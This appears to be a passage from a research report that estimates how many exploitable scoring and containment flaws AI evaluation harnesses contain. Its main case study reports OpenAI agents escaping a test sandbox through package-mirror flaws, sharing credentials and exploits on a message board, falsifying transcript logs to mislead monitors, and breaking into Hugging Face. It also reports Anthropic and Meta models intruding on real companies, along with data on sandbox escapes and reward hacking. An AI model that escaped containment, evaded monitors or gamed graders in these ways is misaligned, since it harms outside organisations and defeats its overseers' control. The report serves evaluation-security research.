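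The audits by Zhu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both covered SWE-bench, MLE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Both teams reported at least one of the same weaknesses, that WebArena accepts answers padded with irrelevant text. Their totals aren't directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues scored benchmarks against a checklist while Wang and colleagues counted findings. The searches also weren't independent, because Wang and colleagues used the earlier paper when they drew up their eight classes.

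The calculation is useless for Terminal-Bench, although the data seem more promising because Zeng and colleagues list exploitable tasks and Wang and colleagues tested an exploit on every task. One flaw affects all 89 tasks, so one list contains every task, and the 47 tasks on the other list are all on both. The formula therefore gives 89 × 47 / 47 = 89, and it would give 89 however many tasks the shorter list contained. The two teams may also have used different versions, since Wang and colleagues give the number of tasks as 89 in one place and 241 in another.

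The three models that attacked the 1,860 tasks could be treated as three searches for flaws. Bercovich and colleagues report between 313 and 323 tasks for each model, but these counts cover the tasks for which they include the model's attempts, whether or not those attempts succeeded. The final round included only tasks that at least one model had already exploited, so a high overlap in that round would give no information about flaws that all three models had missed. A table of which models succeeded on which tasks in the first round would be enough for a rough estimate.

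A better pair of audits is available for strict tests. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* audited all of SWE-bench Pro and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, or about 110 to 175 of them. OpenAI's 30% is about 220 tasks. If OpenAI's list included every task on the contributor's list, the estimated total would be about 220, and if it included only half of them, the estimate would be about 440. Choosing between these estimates requires the task lists, and neither measures how many scoring flaws remain.

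### A base rate for a new harness

Nine of the ten benchmarks that BenchJack exploited had a scoring flaw affecting nearly every task, but some of the ten share a design. FrontierSWE and SkillsBench run on the same framework, and SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified both test the agent's work inside a container that the work has already changed. Counting each pair once leaves eight designs, seven of which had such a flaw. Laplace's standard correction for small samples adds one design with the flaw and one without, which gives an estimated 80% chance (8/10) that a new harness has one. With so few cases, anything from just under 50% to nearly 100% is plausible.

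All ten benchmarks were well known, which could bias the estimate either way. Many people had used them and reported problems, so a private harness that nobody outside the team has examined may be worse. But some popular benchmarks date from a time when few builders expected agents to attack the grader. Age probably matters less than it seems, because SkillsBench and FrontierSWE, which both appeared in 2026, had the same kinds of flaw as the older ones. Researchers are also more likely to publish an audit that finds serious problems than one that finds none. The sample includes no private harness built by a security team, and 80% may well be too high for that kind of harness.

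The 80% also depends on the attacker being able to read all of the benchmark's code, as BenchJack can. An agent taking a private test would have to find the flaw from inside the sandbox, or guess it from similar flaws in public benchmarks.

A reasonable starting estimate is that a single task has a 20% chance of being exploitable, which lies between the 18% and 22% in the two reports on the 1,860 tasks. This assumes an attacker who cannot see the grader's code and is as capable as a model from early 2026. Opus 5's results suggest that 20% is too low for a stronger model, and much too low if that model can read the code. The estimate also comes only from command-line tasks graded by programs, so it may not apply to essays or conversations.

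Together, these figures imply that an agent could cheat on an average of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 84% of tasks in a new harness. Hardly any harness would be close to that average, because in about four out of five a single flaw would expose nearly every task, and in the rest about a fifth of the tasks would be exploitable. In a ten-task harness of the second kind, the chance that no task was exploitable would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, if flaws in different tasks were independent.

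## What the 2026 sandbox failures show about containment flaws

Benchmark audits provide little evidence about containment flaws, because the auditors were trying to fake scores and had no need to leave the sandbox. The best evidence comes from 2026, when agents from several AI companies reached outside systems during tests. In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents used at least four previously unknown flaws in one supporting program within seven weeks. The program's developer then published 43 vulnerabilities in 33 days, more than twice as many as in the previous four and a half years.

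### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given vulnerability into a working exploit. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking, so that the test would measure their full ability. Each agent worked in its own container and had no direct internet access. OpenAI meant these controls to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and contact with forbidden sites, and to let staff trace each model's network activity. All the agents shared a package mirror running JFrog's Artifactory, which could contact the internet.

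In May, agents found that they could leave one another notes in Artifactory, and on 26 May some used a flaw in it to reach the internet. On 26 June, others exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens to become administrators. An alert the next day led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory on 4 July, and responders then discovered the intrusion. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the compromised copy of Artifactory offline, started a rebuilt one, withdrew the shared credentials from new runs and blocked the vulnerable functions.

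Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt copy failed on 6 July. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for material about the test. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after another alert, and disclosed the incident two days later.

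The container and the Artifactory mirror both failed. On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the virtual machine hosting its container, and a second did so independently later that night. The network controls worked as designed and blocked the second agent's direct attempt to contact the internet, so it got around them through the mirror.

OpenAI's report describes between four and six distinct flaws in Artifactory. Four are clear: one in how it fetched outside content, one in token renewal, one in its cache of container images and one in its handling of Ruby packages. The July route to the internet may have used a different fetching flaw from the May one, which would make five. On 9 July Artifactory also issued year-long access tokens to anonymous users, which could have been a sixth flaw or just a bad setting. The report gives a CVE number only for the image cache flaw. The whole sandbox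 had more flaws than these, because the two agents also got control of their virtual machines, in a way the report does not explain.

The most useful measurement is the time between the restart and the next escape, which was at most 24 hours. If Artifactory had contained only one or two flaws that these agents could find, closing one should have delayed them for longer. But OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack while agents could still use the message board and reach the internet through Artifactory, so the model may have already learned where to look. A model without that training might have needed much longer.

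### How many agents were searching

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of the search effort. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. It found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts are approximate because METR relied on AI models to read most of the material and found that those models made mistakes.

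Most of the agents were not searching for a way out, and nobody has published how many searched and failed, so the discovery rate for a single agent is unknown. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts the computing time behind the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours, or about 340 years on one processor. Divided among four to six flaws, that is 500,000 to 750,000 GPU hours per flaw. This is probably far more than the time needed to find one, since the agents spent much of their time on their assigned tasks and on attacking Hugging Face.

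Because the agents shared their findings, the total search effort mattered more than any one agent's ability. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. If the agents are isolated, about two of them will be able to use the flaw, but if they share a message board, all of them can. In one case, agents worked out how to make their transcripts show a command other than the one they had run, then posted the technique for others to use. METR found clear signs of the technique in at least 96 transcripts.

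METR's finding of altered logs is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no tampering attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR's evidence is more specific, including a test command whose recorded output was plainly false. The alterations METR found were small, but they mean a count of flaws taken from an agent's own logs could be too low.

Task defects that don't give agents undeserved credit can still increase the risk of an escape. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and some of those are probably impossible. According to OpenAI, the 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task has a reason to keep examining everything else it can reach. Repairing or removing the impossible tasks would probably have made agents search less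 for containment flaws, even without changing the sandbox.

The same harness also had a scoring flaw that affected every task. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its secret answers. METR believes OpenAI's grader would have accepted answers obtained this way. The agents didn't rely on them because they wrongly thought a model would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Much of what they did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn about this supposed check and defeat it.

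### Forty-three advisories in 33 days

JFrog publishes a list of Artifactory's known vulnerabilities. It has 63 entries.

| Publication date | Entries | Entries that credit an outside finder |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to August 2024 | 19 | 18 |
| January 2026 | 1 | 0 |
| 27 July 2026 | 13 | 0 |
| 12 August 2026 | 25 | 0 |
| 25 August 2026 | 4 | 0 |
| 28 August 2026 | 1 | 0 |

JFrog published 43 vulnerabilities in Artifactory in the 33 days from 27 July 2026, and rated one critical and 17 high. As of early July, it had published one in almost two years. At that rate, the expected number for those 33 days was about 0.05, and at the faster rate of 2021 to 2024 it was 0.65. Someone judging by these earlier disclosures in early July would probably have concluded that Artifactory had almost no undiscovered vulnerabilities.

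OpenAI's agents account for only a few of the 43 entries. One entry has the CVE number that OpenAI reported, and two others match the flaws in token renewal and Ruby packages. Some of the entries about fetching outside content probably match the agents' routes to the internet. But even if all six possible flaws are on the list, 37 entries describe something else. JFrog says it credits the researchers behind each finding, yet none of the entries names a finder. The rest could have come from OpenAI, which used its own models to search critical infrastructure after the incident, from JFrog's staff or from other customers.

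More searching is a likely explanation for the jump. JFrog lists every earlier version as affected for 35 of the 43 entries, which suggests that most of the flaws were old. Suppliers don't always check old versions carefully, so the true share may be lower. The entries also come in clusters, as one would expect if people found one example and then looked for others. Fourteen concern a missing permission check, and six concern requests that Artifactory could be tricked into sending to the wrong place. Ozment merged related discoveries of this kind before fitting his models. The 43 entries fall into 13 official weakness types, so they represent between 13 and 43 separate discoveries.

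The older entries also fit this explanation. Security teams at Michelin and Apple found 12 of the 19, and all seven of Michelin's appeared between March and July 2022. The publication rate in those years depended heavily on when these two teams were looking.

JFrog also seems to have changed what it discloses. It had fixed at least four of the 43 flaws long before publishing them. For example, it fixed one in version 7.133.6 but didn't publish it until that series had reached 7.133.27. Almost all the older entries came from outsiders, so JFrog may previously have fixed the flaws its own staff found but not announced them.

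New code explains fewer of the flaws. Eight entries affect only more recent versions, and just three of those are limited to 7.161, the newest series on the list. One of the eight affects two separate ranges of versions within the 7.161 series, which suggests that JFrog may have fixed the flaw and later reintroduced it by accident.

The list doesn't show how much of the jump came from more searching and how much from changed disclosure. The difference hardly matters to an evaluator, because either way the vulnerabilities were in the software and missing from the public record. Judging by the version numbers, the copy of Artifactory that OpenAI rebuilt on 6 July probably still contained more than 30 of the 43 vulnerabilities that JFrog would publish by the end of August.

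The absence of entries after 28 August is not reassuring either. According to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, an update of 26 October fixed "several high severity security issues", but JFrog is withholding the details and CVE numbers until it completes a review. It has also put new releases behind a login. Both measures may protect customers who have not updated, but they make the public count even less reliable as a measure of the number of flaws.

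### How many of them an agent could reach

The advisories allow a rough estimate of the share of vulnerabilities an agent could reach, which studies of vulnerability density do not measure. According to JFrog's short descriptions, anonymous users can exploit eight of the 43 vulnerabilities, and ordinary or low-privileged users can exploit another 20. Nine require special access, such as a particular administrative role or write access to stored session data. The other six descriptions don't state what access an attacker needs.

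An agent with ordinary shared credentials, like those OpenAI provided, could therefore reach at least 28 of the 43 flaws, or 65%. An agent with only anonymous access could reach at least eight, or 19%. Both shares could be too high for a particular mirror, since many of the flaws affect only one package type, which the mirror may not offer. They could also be too low for an agent that uses one flaw to gain the permissions it needs for another.

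Reaching a flaw is not always enough for an agent to escape. Many of the 28 flaws only reveal the names or descriptions of private packages, which would rarely help. The six that make Artifactory send requests to unintended places come closer to providing a complete escape path, because agents reached the internet through flaws of this type. JFrog published four of these six on 27 July and the other two on 25 August, so the first round of repairs had not removed them all.

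The earlier estimate from code size used a hypothetical package mirror with 20 vulnerabilities, a tenth of them reachable. Artifactory had at least 43, and an agent could probably reach more than half of them. A tenth now looks much too low for a service that exists to answer requests from the sandbox.

### Incidents at other laboratories

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a Claude model broke into real organisations' systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation. The tests involved an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and a misconfiguration had left its machines connected to the internet.

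Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, so the models initially treated the real systems as part of the exercise. They broke into those systems with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, and left the test environment without exploiting a novel flaw. In one run, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The earliest incident dates from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until late July.

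Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the chance that a sandbox had a containment flaw could be much higher. The connection could have been open in thousands of other runs in which the model solved its task normally or never tried an outside address.

In a similar incident, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a company and changed its internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Irregular had run this test too. Its spokesperson said that it was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed and did not involve a sandbox escape, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). It was still a containment flaw by the definition used here, because the agent reached systems outside its sandbox. But the Anthropic and Meta incidents should count as one flaw that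 affected two customers. Little information about the mistake is public. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter asking Meta to describe the misconfiguration and say what isolation standards applied.

In a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had given it internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains. The testers had relied on the model to stay within its task, so no barrier failed.

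Anthropic had also tested containment deliberately, by telling an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to try to escape from a restricted environment. The model succeeded with a "moderately sophisticated" exploit, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), so the environment had at least one complete path out. The test can't be used to estimate how often agents escape when nobody has asked them to.

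### Vulnerability records for sandbox software

Published vulnerability records for the software that isolates agents are as hard to interpret as those for Artifactory. The Linux kernel, which all containers on a machine share, has by far the most. Its developers began issuing their own CVE numbers in February 2024, and they assign one to almost any bug fix that might affect security. The increase in records in 2024 came largely from this policy, and the kernel now receives thousands a year. Most concern devices or functions that a given sandbox does not use.

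The program runc, which starts containers for Docker and many other systems, has fewer records, but they are more relevant. Researchers published ways to escape from its containers in 2019, 2024 and 2025. Google's gVisor handles most of a program's requests itself instead of passing them to the kernel, and Amazon's Firecracker runs each workload in a small virtual machine. gVisor and Firecracker each had only a handful of records by the end of 2025.

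Some of that difference is probably real, since gVisor and Firecracker are much smaller than the kernel and expose less to the agent. But Artifactory's record was also short until people searched harder, so the length of a sandbox's record is weak evidence of how secure it is.

A single known flaw can let agents take control of a machine if nobody has installed the fix. OpenAI reports that its agents discovered on 19 July that the machine hosting Artifactory ran a version of the Linux kernel with a recently published vulnerability. They found a public exploit, adapted it and took control of the machine. An evaluator could have detected this weakness by checking the installed kernel version against published vulnerabilities, which is much easier than estimating the number of unknown flaws.

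### Novel flaws and ordinary mistakes

Novel flaws caused fewer than half of the failures that the companies have described.

| Failure | Cause | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents exchange notes, May to July | Shared credentials, and later folders that agents could create | Permitted feature |
| OpenAI: agents write to outside sites, 26 May | Permitted web cache, and login tokens that people had left online | Permitted feature |
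| OpenAI: agents reach the internet through Artifactory, 26 May and 8 July | One or two flaws in fetching content | Novel flaw |
| OpenAI: agents become administrators, 26 June | Flaw in token renewal, used with shared credentials | Novel flaw |
| OpenAI: agents control their virtual machines, 9 July | Not published | Unknown |
| OpenAI: agents replace a trusted container image, 9 July | Flaw in the image cache | Novel flaw |
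| OpenAI: agents run code on Artifactory, 13 July | Flaw in handling Ruby packages | Novel flaw |
| OpenAI: agents control the machine beneath Artifactory, 19 July | Published kernel vulnerability | Known flaw |
| OpenAI: agents become administrators again, 19 July | Secret keys that earlier agents had left in a readable cache | Exposed credentials |
| Anthropic and Meta: agents break into outside companies | Irregular's open internet connection | Misconfiguration |
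| AI Security Institute: agent acts without authorisation online | Deliberate internet access | Permitted feature |

The exact proportions mean little, because someone could reasonably split or merge several rows. But OpenAI's case shows how much exploiting the novel flaws depended on ordinary weaknesses. The agents needed the shared credentials to exploit the flaw in token renewal, and they used the message board to pass on techniques and stolen passwords. An audit that looked only for unknown coding errors would have missed both the shared credentials and the message board.

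In the other companies' incidents, the fact that agents used no novel flaw is weak evidence about whether the sandboxes contained any. An agent that already has an open internet connection has no reason to look for a harder way out. If Irregular had closed the connection, some agents might have given up, while others might have begun to probe the software around them as OpenAI's did. Correcting misconfigurations is still worthwhile, but it may lead agents to find novel flaws that they hadn't needed before.

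The known incidents are also an incomplete sample. Anthropic found its three incidents only by searching old transcripts, and the two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions. Other laboratories could have had similar failures without knowing, especially if they did not keep complete logs or never reviewed them.

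## How the number of usable flaws grows with agent capability

A harness contains the same flaws whichever agent runs in it, but a stronger agent can use more of them. It may find the same flaws faster, in which case evaluators can make up for an older model's weakness by searching for longer. It may also find kinds of flaw that the older model would never find, however long the search. Results from 2026 show signs of both. They also show that an agent's ability to exploit flaws is a poor guide to how often it will try.

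### Faster search and wider access

The formula F(t) = Σ (1 − e^(−λᵢt)) gives the number of flaws an agent can expect to find with search effort t, where λᵢ is the discovery rate of flaw i. The simplest way to represent a stronger agent is to multiply every rate by the same number c. The expected number of finds becomes

Σ (1 − e^(−cλᵢt)) = F(ct)

so the stronger agent finds in one hour what the weaker one finds in c hours. In this multiplier model, capability and effort are interchangeable, and a weak agent with a large enough budget can find anything a strong one can.

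How fast the number of finds grows depends on how the discovery rates are spread. Suppose k flaws have rates between 0.001 and 0.002 per hour, k more have rates between 0.002 and 0.004, and so on over a wide range. Doubling the agent's capability doubles every rate, which moves each group up into the place of the one above it and brings one more group within reach. Each doubling therefore adds k flaws:

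F(ct) = F(t) + k × log₂ c

If each tenfold range of rates contains ten flaws, as in the earlier example, k is about 3, and an agent eight times as capable finds about nine more flaws. The total grows faster if hard flaws outnumber easy ones. For example, if each group has 40% more flaws than the next easier group, every doubling raises the total by about 40%.

In the access model, a weak agent has a discovery rate of zero for some flaws. Suppose a harness has 10 flaws that an agent can find by reading settings and 30 that it can find only by working out how a program uses memory. An agent that can't analyze memory use will find at most 10 flaws, however long it searches. The first agent that can may find many of the other 30 in its first test, and evaluators could not have predicted this from the weaker agents' failures.

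In a short test, a weaker agent that finds flaws very rarely looks the same as one that never finds them. Evaluators can tell the two cases apart by giving the weaker agent much more time and seeing whether it catches up with the stronger one.

As an agent becomes more capable, the number of complete paths it can use can grow faster than the number of single flaws it can use, because it has to succeed at every step of a path. An agent that manages each of five steps half the time completes the path 3% of the time. If it manages each step 80% of the time, it completes the path 33% of the time.

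### What extra effort adds in fuzzing

The best test of the constant gain per doubling comes from fuzzing. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They treated six hours on one machine as equivalent to 45 minutes on eight, instead of running larger groups of machines. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly.

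For 263 of the programs, each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of crashes. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the number of machines explained almost 99% of the variation. In another set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, 32 machines found only about four more of these vulnerabilities in eight minutes than one machine did.

Finding the same flaws again is much easier. By the same calculation, 512 machines could reproduce in under a minute the crashes that one machine had taken nearly six hours to find. So a large group of agents will quickly find any flaw that a small group has already found, but may find few others.

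The straight line does not always hold. In Böhme and Falk's simulations, it appeared when there were many flaws with widely spread discovery rates, but not when there was a single flaw, whose chance of discovery rose roughly in proportion to the number of machines until it reached about 63%. Of six programs they fuzzed for longer, three showed smaller gains with each doubling. For one of the six, the library libxml2, the amount of code reached suddenly began to grow faster. The paper gives no cause, but the fuzzer may have got past a check into code it could not reach before, which would be a small example of the access model.

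Much of this evidence measures how much code was reached, not how many flaws were found, but the two seem to be related. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier research in which the number of bugs found rose roughly in proportion to the code explored. More importantly, fuzzers mostly guess, while an AI agent can read the code and work out where to look. Security researchers who commented on Böhme and Falk's results noted that a better fuzzer can reduce the resources needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude. A new AI model can bring the same reduction without additional machines.

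### Exploits by model

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they got out of their sandbox, also provides the most detailed comparison of models. It gave seven models 898 real vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it, and two hours per task. A model had to turn the vulnerability into an exploit that retrieved a secret. A judge then checked whether it had used the intended vulnerability or a different one. The researchers first switched off standard defences, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses, then repeated the successful tasks with those defences on.

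| Model | Exploits of the intended flaw | Secrets obtained another way | Intended exploits with defences on | Cost per intended exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 69 | 45 | Not published |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 90 | 21 | $260 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 11 | 3 | $420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 21 | 0 | $1,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 6 | 0 | $680 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 2 | 0 | $440 |
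| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 7 | 0 | $1,430 |

The last column divides the cost of attempting all 898 tasks by the number of intended exploits.

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview made almost the same number of model calls per task, 286 and 289, but Mythos Preview produced ten times as many exploits. When both had six hours per task, Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, with roughly 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours.

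This favours the access model. Under a pure multiplier, Mythos Preview's results would be a faster version of Opus 4.6's, with the same long pause at about 15 exploits unless the multiplier were very large. But Opus 4.6 may have plateaued partly because it gave up. In the two-hour test, it spent an average of only 67 minutes on a task, and a fresh attempt might have gone better than a longer one.

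Growth also varies by type of software, so one multiplier is not enough. Mythos Preview exploited more vulnerabilities than GPT-5.5 in ordinary programs (107 to 71) but fewer in the Linux kernel (12 to 22). No other model exploited more than one kernel vulnerability. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, successes rose about 1.9-fold on ordinary programs and 22-fold on the kernel. An evaluator whose sandbox depends on the kernel could therefore have badly underestimated GPT-5.5 by extrapolating from its overall score.

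The secrets that models obtained through other flaws are especially relevant to harnesses, because nobody had pointed the models to those flaws. Some were known vulnerabilities in old software, but Wang, Schiller and colleagues found that agents sometimes judged the intended vulnerability unusable and searched for a new one. If the benchmark had given credit for the secret alone, 43% of GPT-5.5's passes would have been undeserved, compared with 17% of GPT-5.4's. This share does not always rise with capability (it was 58% for Opus 4.6 and 31% for Mythos Preview), but the two strongest models would have had by far the most undeserved passes.

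The lists of exploits can also test capture-recapture on two different models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both succeeded on 91 tasks, which gives an estimated total of 157 × 120 / 91, or 207. All the models' runs together, including the six-hour ones, succeeded on 239 tasks. The true total is probably much higher, because the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI, a research group, that 60% to 70% of the tasks, or about 540 to 630, are possible with defences off.

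By late summer, models had solved 700 of the 898 tasks at least once in OpenAI's own evaluations, almost three times the 239 that Wang, Schiller and colleagues had recorded in May. OpenAI's models had many more attempts and often more time to reason, and some may have used unintended flaws. Even so, within months the May total was far too low as an estimate of the number of exploitable tasks.

### Escape rates

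*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) measured how often models escaped from SandboxEscapeBench's 18 deliberately weakened containers. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

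Average success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, as the multiplier model predicts for flaws of widely varying difficulty, but success rates differed greatly between difficulty levels. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at tasks of medium difficulty and in none at the two hardest levels.

About two months after publication, the researchers tested newer models with 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview escaped from each of the 18 containers at least once. It failed 14 times, so its success rate was about 84% if it made 90 attempts, as the earlier models did. In all 14 failures, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because of something the agent did, so 84% may understate its ability. Some of the improvement over Opus 4.5 came from the newer models' token budget, which was 40 times larger.

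Newer models are not always better at escaping a sandbox. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, well below the older GPT-5's rate. In 92% of its failures, it stopped using its tools before its budget ran out, while Opus 4.5 always continued to the end. An evaluator who concluded from the 27% that GPT-5.2 was safe to run in a weak sandbox would be relying partly on its tendency to stop early.

These rates are for known flaws that the researchers planted, so they don't measure how often agents escape from a normal sandbox. Although the researchers were specialists building a test of sandbox security, they also left four ways out by accident, including default login credentials, and models found all four during development.

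### Finding flaws in real software

To escape through an unknown flaw, an agent has to find it and then exploit it. Marchand and colleagues separated these abilities by telling two models which weakness each container had. With small token budgets, the hint helped both models a great deal, which suggests that finding the flaw was the main obstacle at those budgets. With larger budgets, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

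Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on both abilities. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The later Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview, completing 36.7% of the tasks in a test of long attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

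The evidence that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 large organisations, the number of published vulnerabilities rated high or critical was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. These increases coincided with the model's release, but also with up to $100 million in free usage for organisations searching their own software. In the multiplier model, tripling spending has the same effect as tripling capability, so we can't tell from the counts alone which was responsible.

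Mozilla reported that Mythos Preview matched elite human researchers but found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, it found one minor vulnerability and made four false reports. This evidence suggests that Mythos Preview mainly searched faster. But it could also build exploits that earlier models could not, so a harness might contain flaws that weaker agents had already found but could not use.

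Mythos Preview's biggest advantage may be in combining steps. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both saw it join several minor bugs into a serious exploit. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on single hacking puzzles but a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on one of AISI's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. The number of attack paths an agent can complete should grow this way as it becomes more reliable at each step.

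### Ability and inclination

An agent that can exploit a flaw may still do the task honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks they could solve honestly but that also offered shortcuts, such as reading the grader's notes or inventing intermediate results. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Success rate | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
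|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Opus 4.5 and o3 performed about equally well on the tasks, but o3 exploited shortcuts far more often. Training seems to explain much of the difference. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were built from the same base model, but R1-Zero's further training relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. These models are old, and current ones may exploit shortcuts at very different rates.

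Every model cheated more often on the harder tasks, which offered the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly. The two measured rates of zero came from so few attempts that the true rates could have been as high as 1.3%. An evaluator who measures an agent's honesty on easy tasks will probably overestimate its honesty on hard ones.

OpenAI's findings show the effect of difficulty much more strongly. The 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of those discussed on the unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed its agents, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the board. They may have become more willing to break the rules as honest methods failed, or they may simply have had more time to find the board. In either case, agents with a larger reasoning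 budget searched more for flaws as well as working more on the task.

Training can also change an agent's inclination to probe. OpenAI found that probing of forbidden infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the July incident. Probing sometimes led to a reward, which made the model more likely to probe again.

Instructions can reduce such attacks. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the prompts and software from its commercial coding product cut attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100, although this result does not isolate the effect of the prompts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) found a much smaller effect on a different kind of cheating, using shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. Judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as cheating. Prompts that stressed valid results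 lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted work they had recognised as invalid. Agents may be easier to discourage from breaking into a server than from using a convenient but misleading pattern in a dataset.

If good instructions cut attacks a hundredfold, the chance of an escape can fall by much less, especially when the harness's remaining flaws are easy to find. In the earlier example, 20,000 agents each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a flaw, and the chance that at least one found it was 86%. If only 200 of them search, that chance falls to 2%. But if each agent has a 1-in-100 chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one of the 200 finds it is still 87%.

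### Many agents sharing what they find

A group of agents can use more flaws if its members share what they find. If m similar agents work separately, each can use only the flaws it found itself, which number F(t) on average. If they share their finds and their searches are independent, each can use F(mt). If each doubling of t adds k flaws, sharing gives every agent k × log₂ m more. For the roughly 1,200 agents that METR counted on OpenAI's message board, this is about 10 × k. The real gain would be smaller, because copies of one model tend to search the same places.

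Sharing matters even more for a path that needs two flaws. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding each flaw. If the agents are isolated, a single agent has to find both, and the chance that any of them does is about 0.12%. If they share, different agents can find the two flaws, and the chance rises to 49%.

Events on the message board followed this pattern. One agent found login credentials for Hugging Face and posted them, and other agents used them in later runs. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports that agents took at most four hours to develop their cheat for all of ExploitGym. After that, even agents that could not have discovered the cheat could use it, which a test of one isolated agent would not have shown.

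Fuzzers also benefit from sharing discoveries. Böhme and Falk ran 32 fuzzers that build on their own earlier discoveries. The fuzzers reached much more code when they shared these discoveries. Without sharing, they did little better than 32 simpler fuzzers that didn't use earlier discoveries.

A weaker model can also exploit flaws that a stronger one fails to exploit. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 29 tasks that Mythos Preview failed, although Mythos Preview was stronger overall. Evaluators who let several models use the same package mirror should therefore assume that the models can together exploit more flaws than the best one can alone.

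### Whether defenders keep pace

Evaluators can search the harness with the same models before a test and repair what they find. A flaw then matters only if the defenders miss it and the agent finds it. With defensive effort D and agent effort A, the probability of this for flaw i is e^(−λᵢD) × (1 − e^(−λᵢA)). Adding it up over flaws spread evenly across doublings gives an expected number of

k × log₂(1 + A/D)

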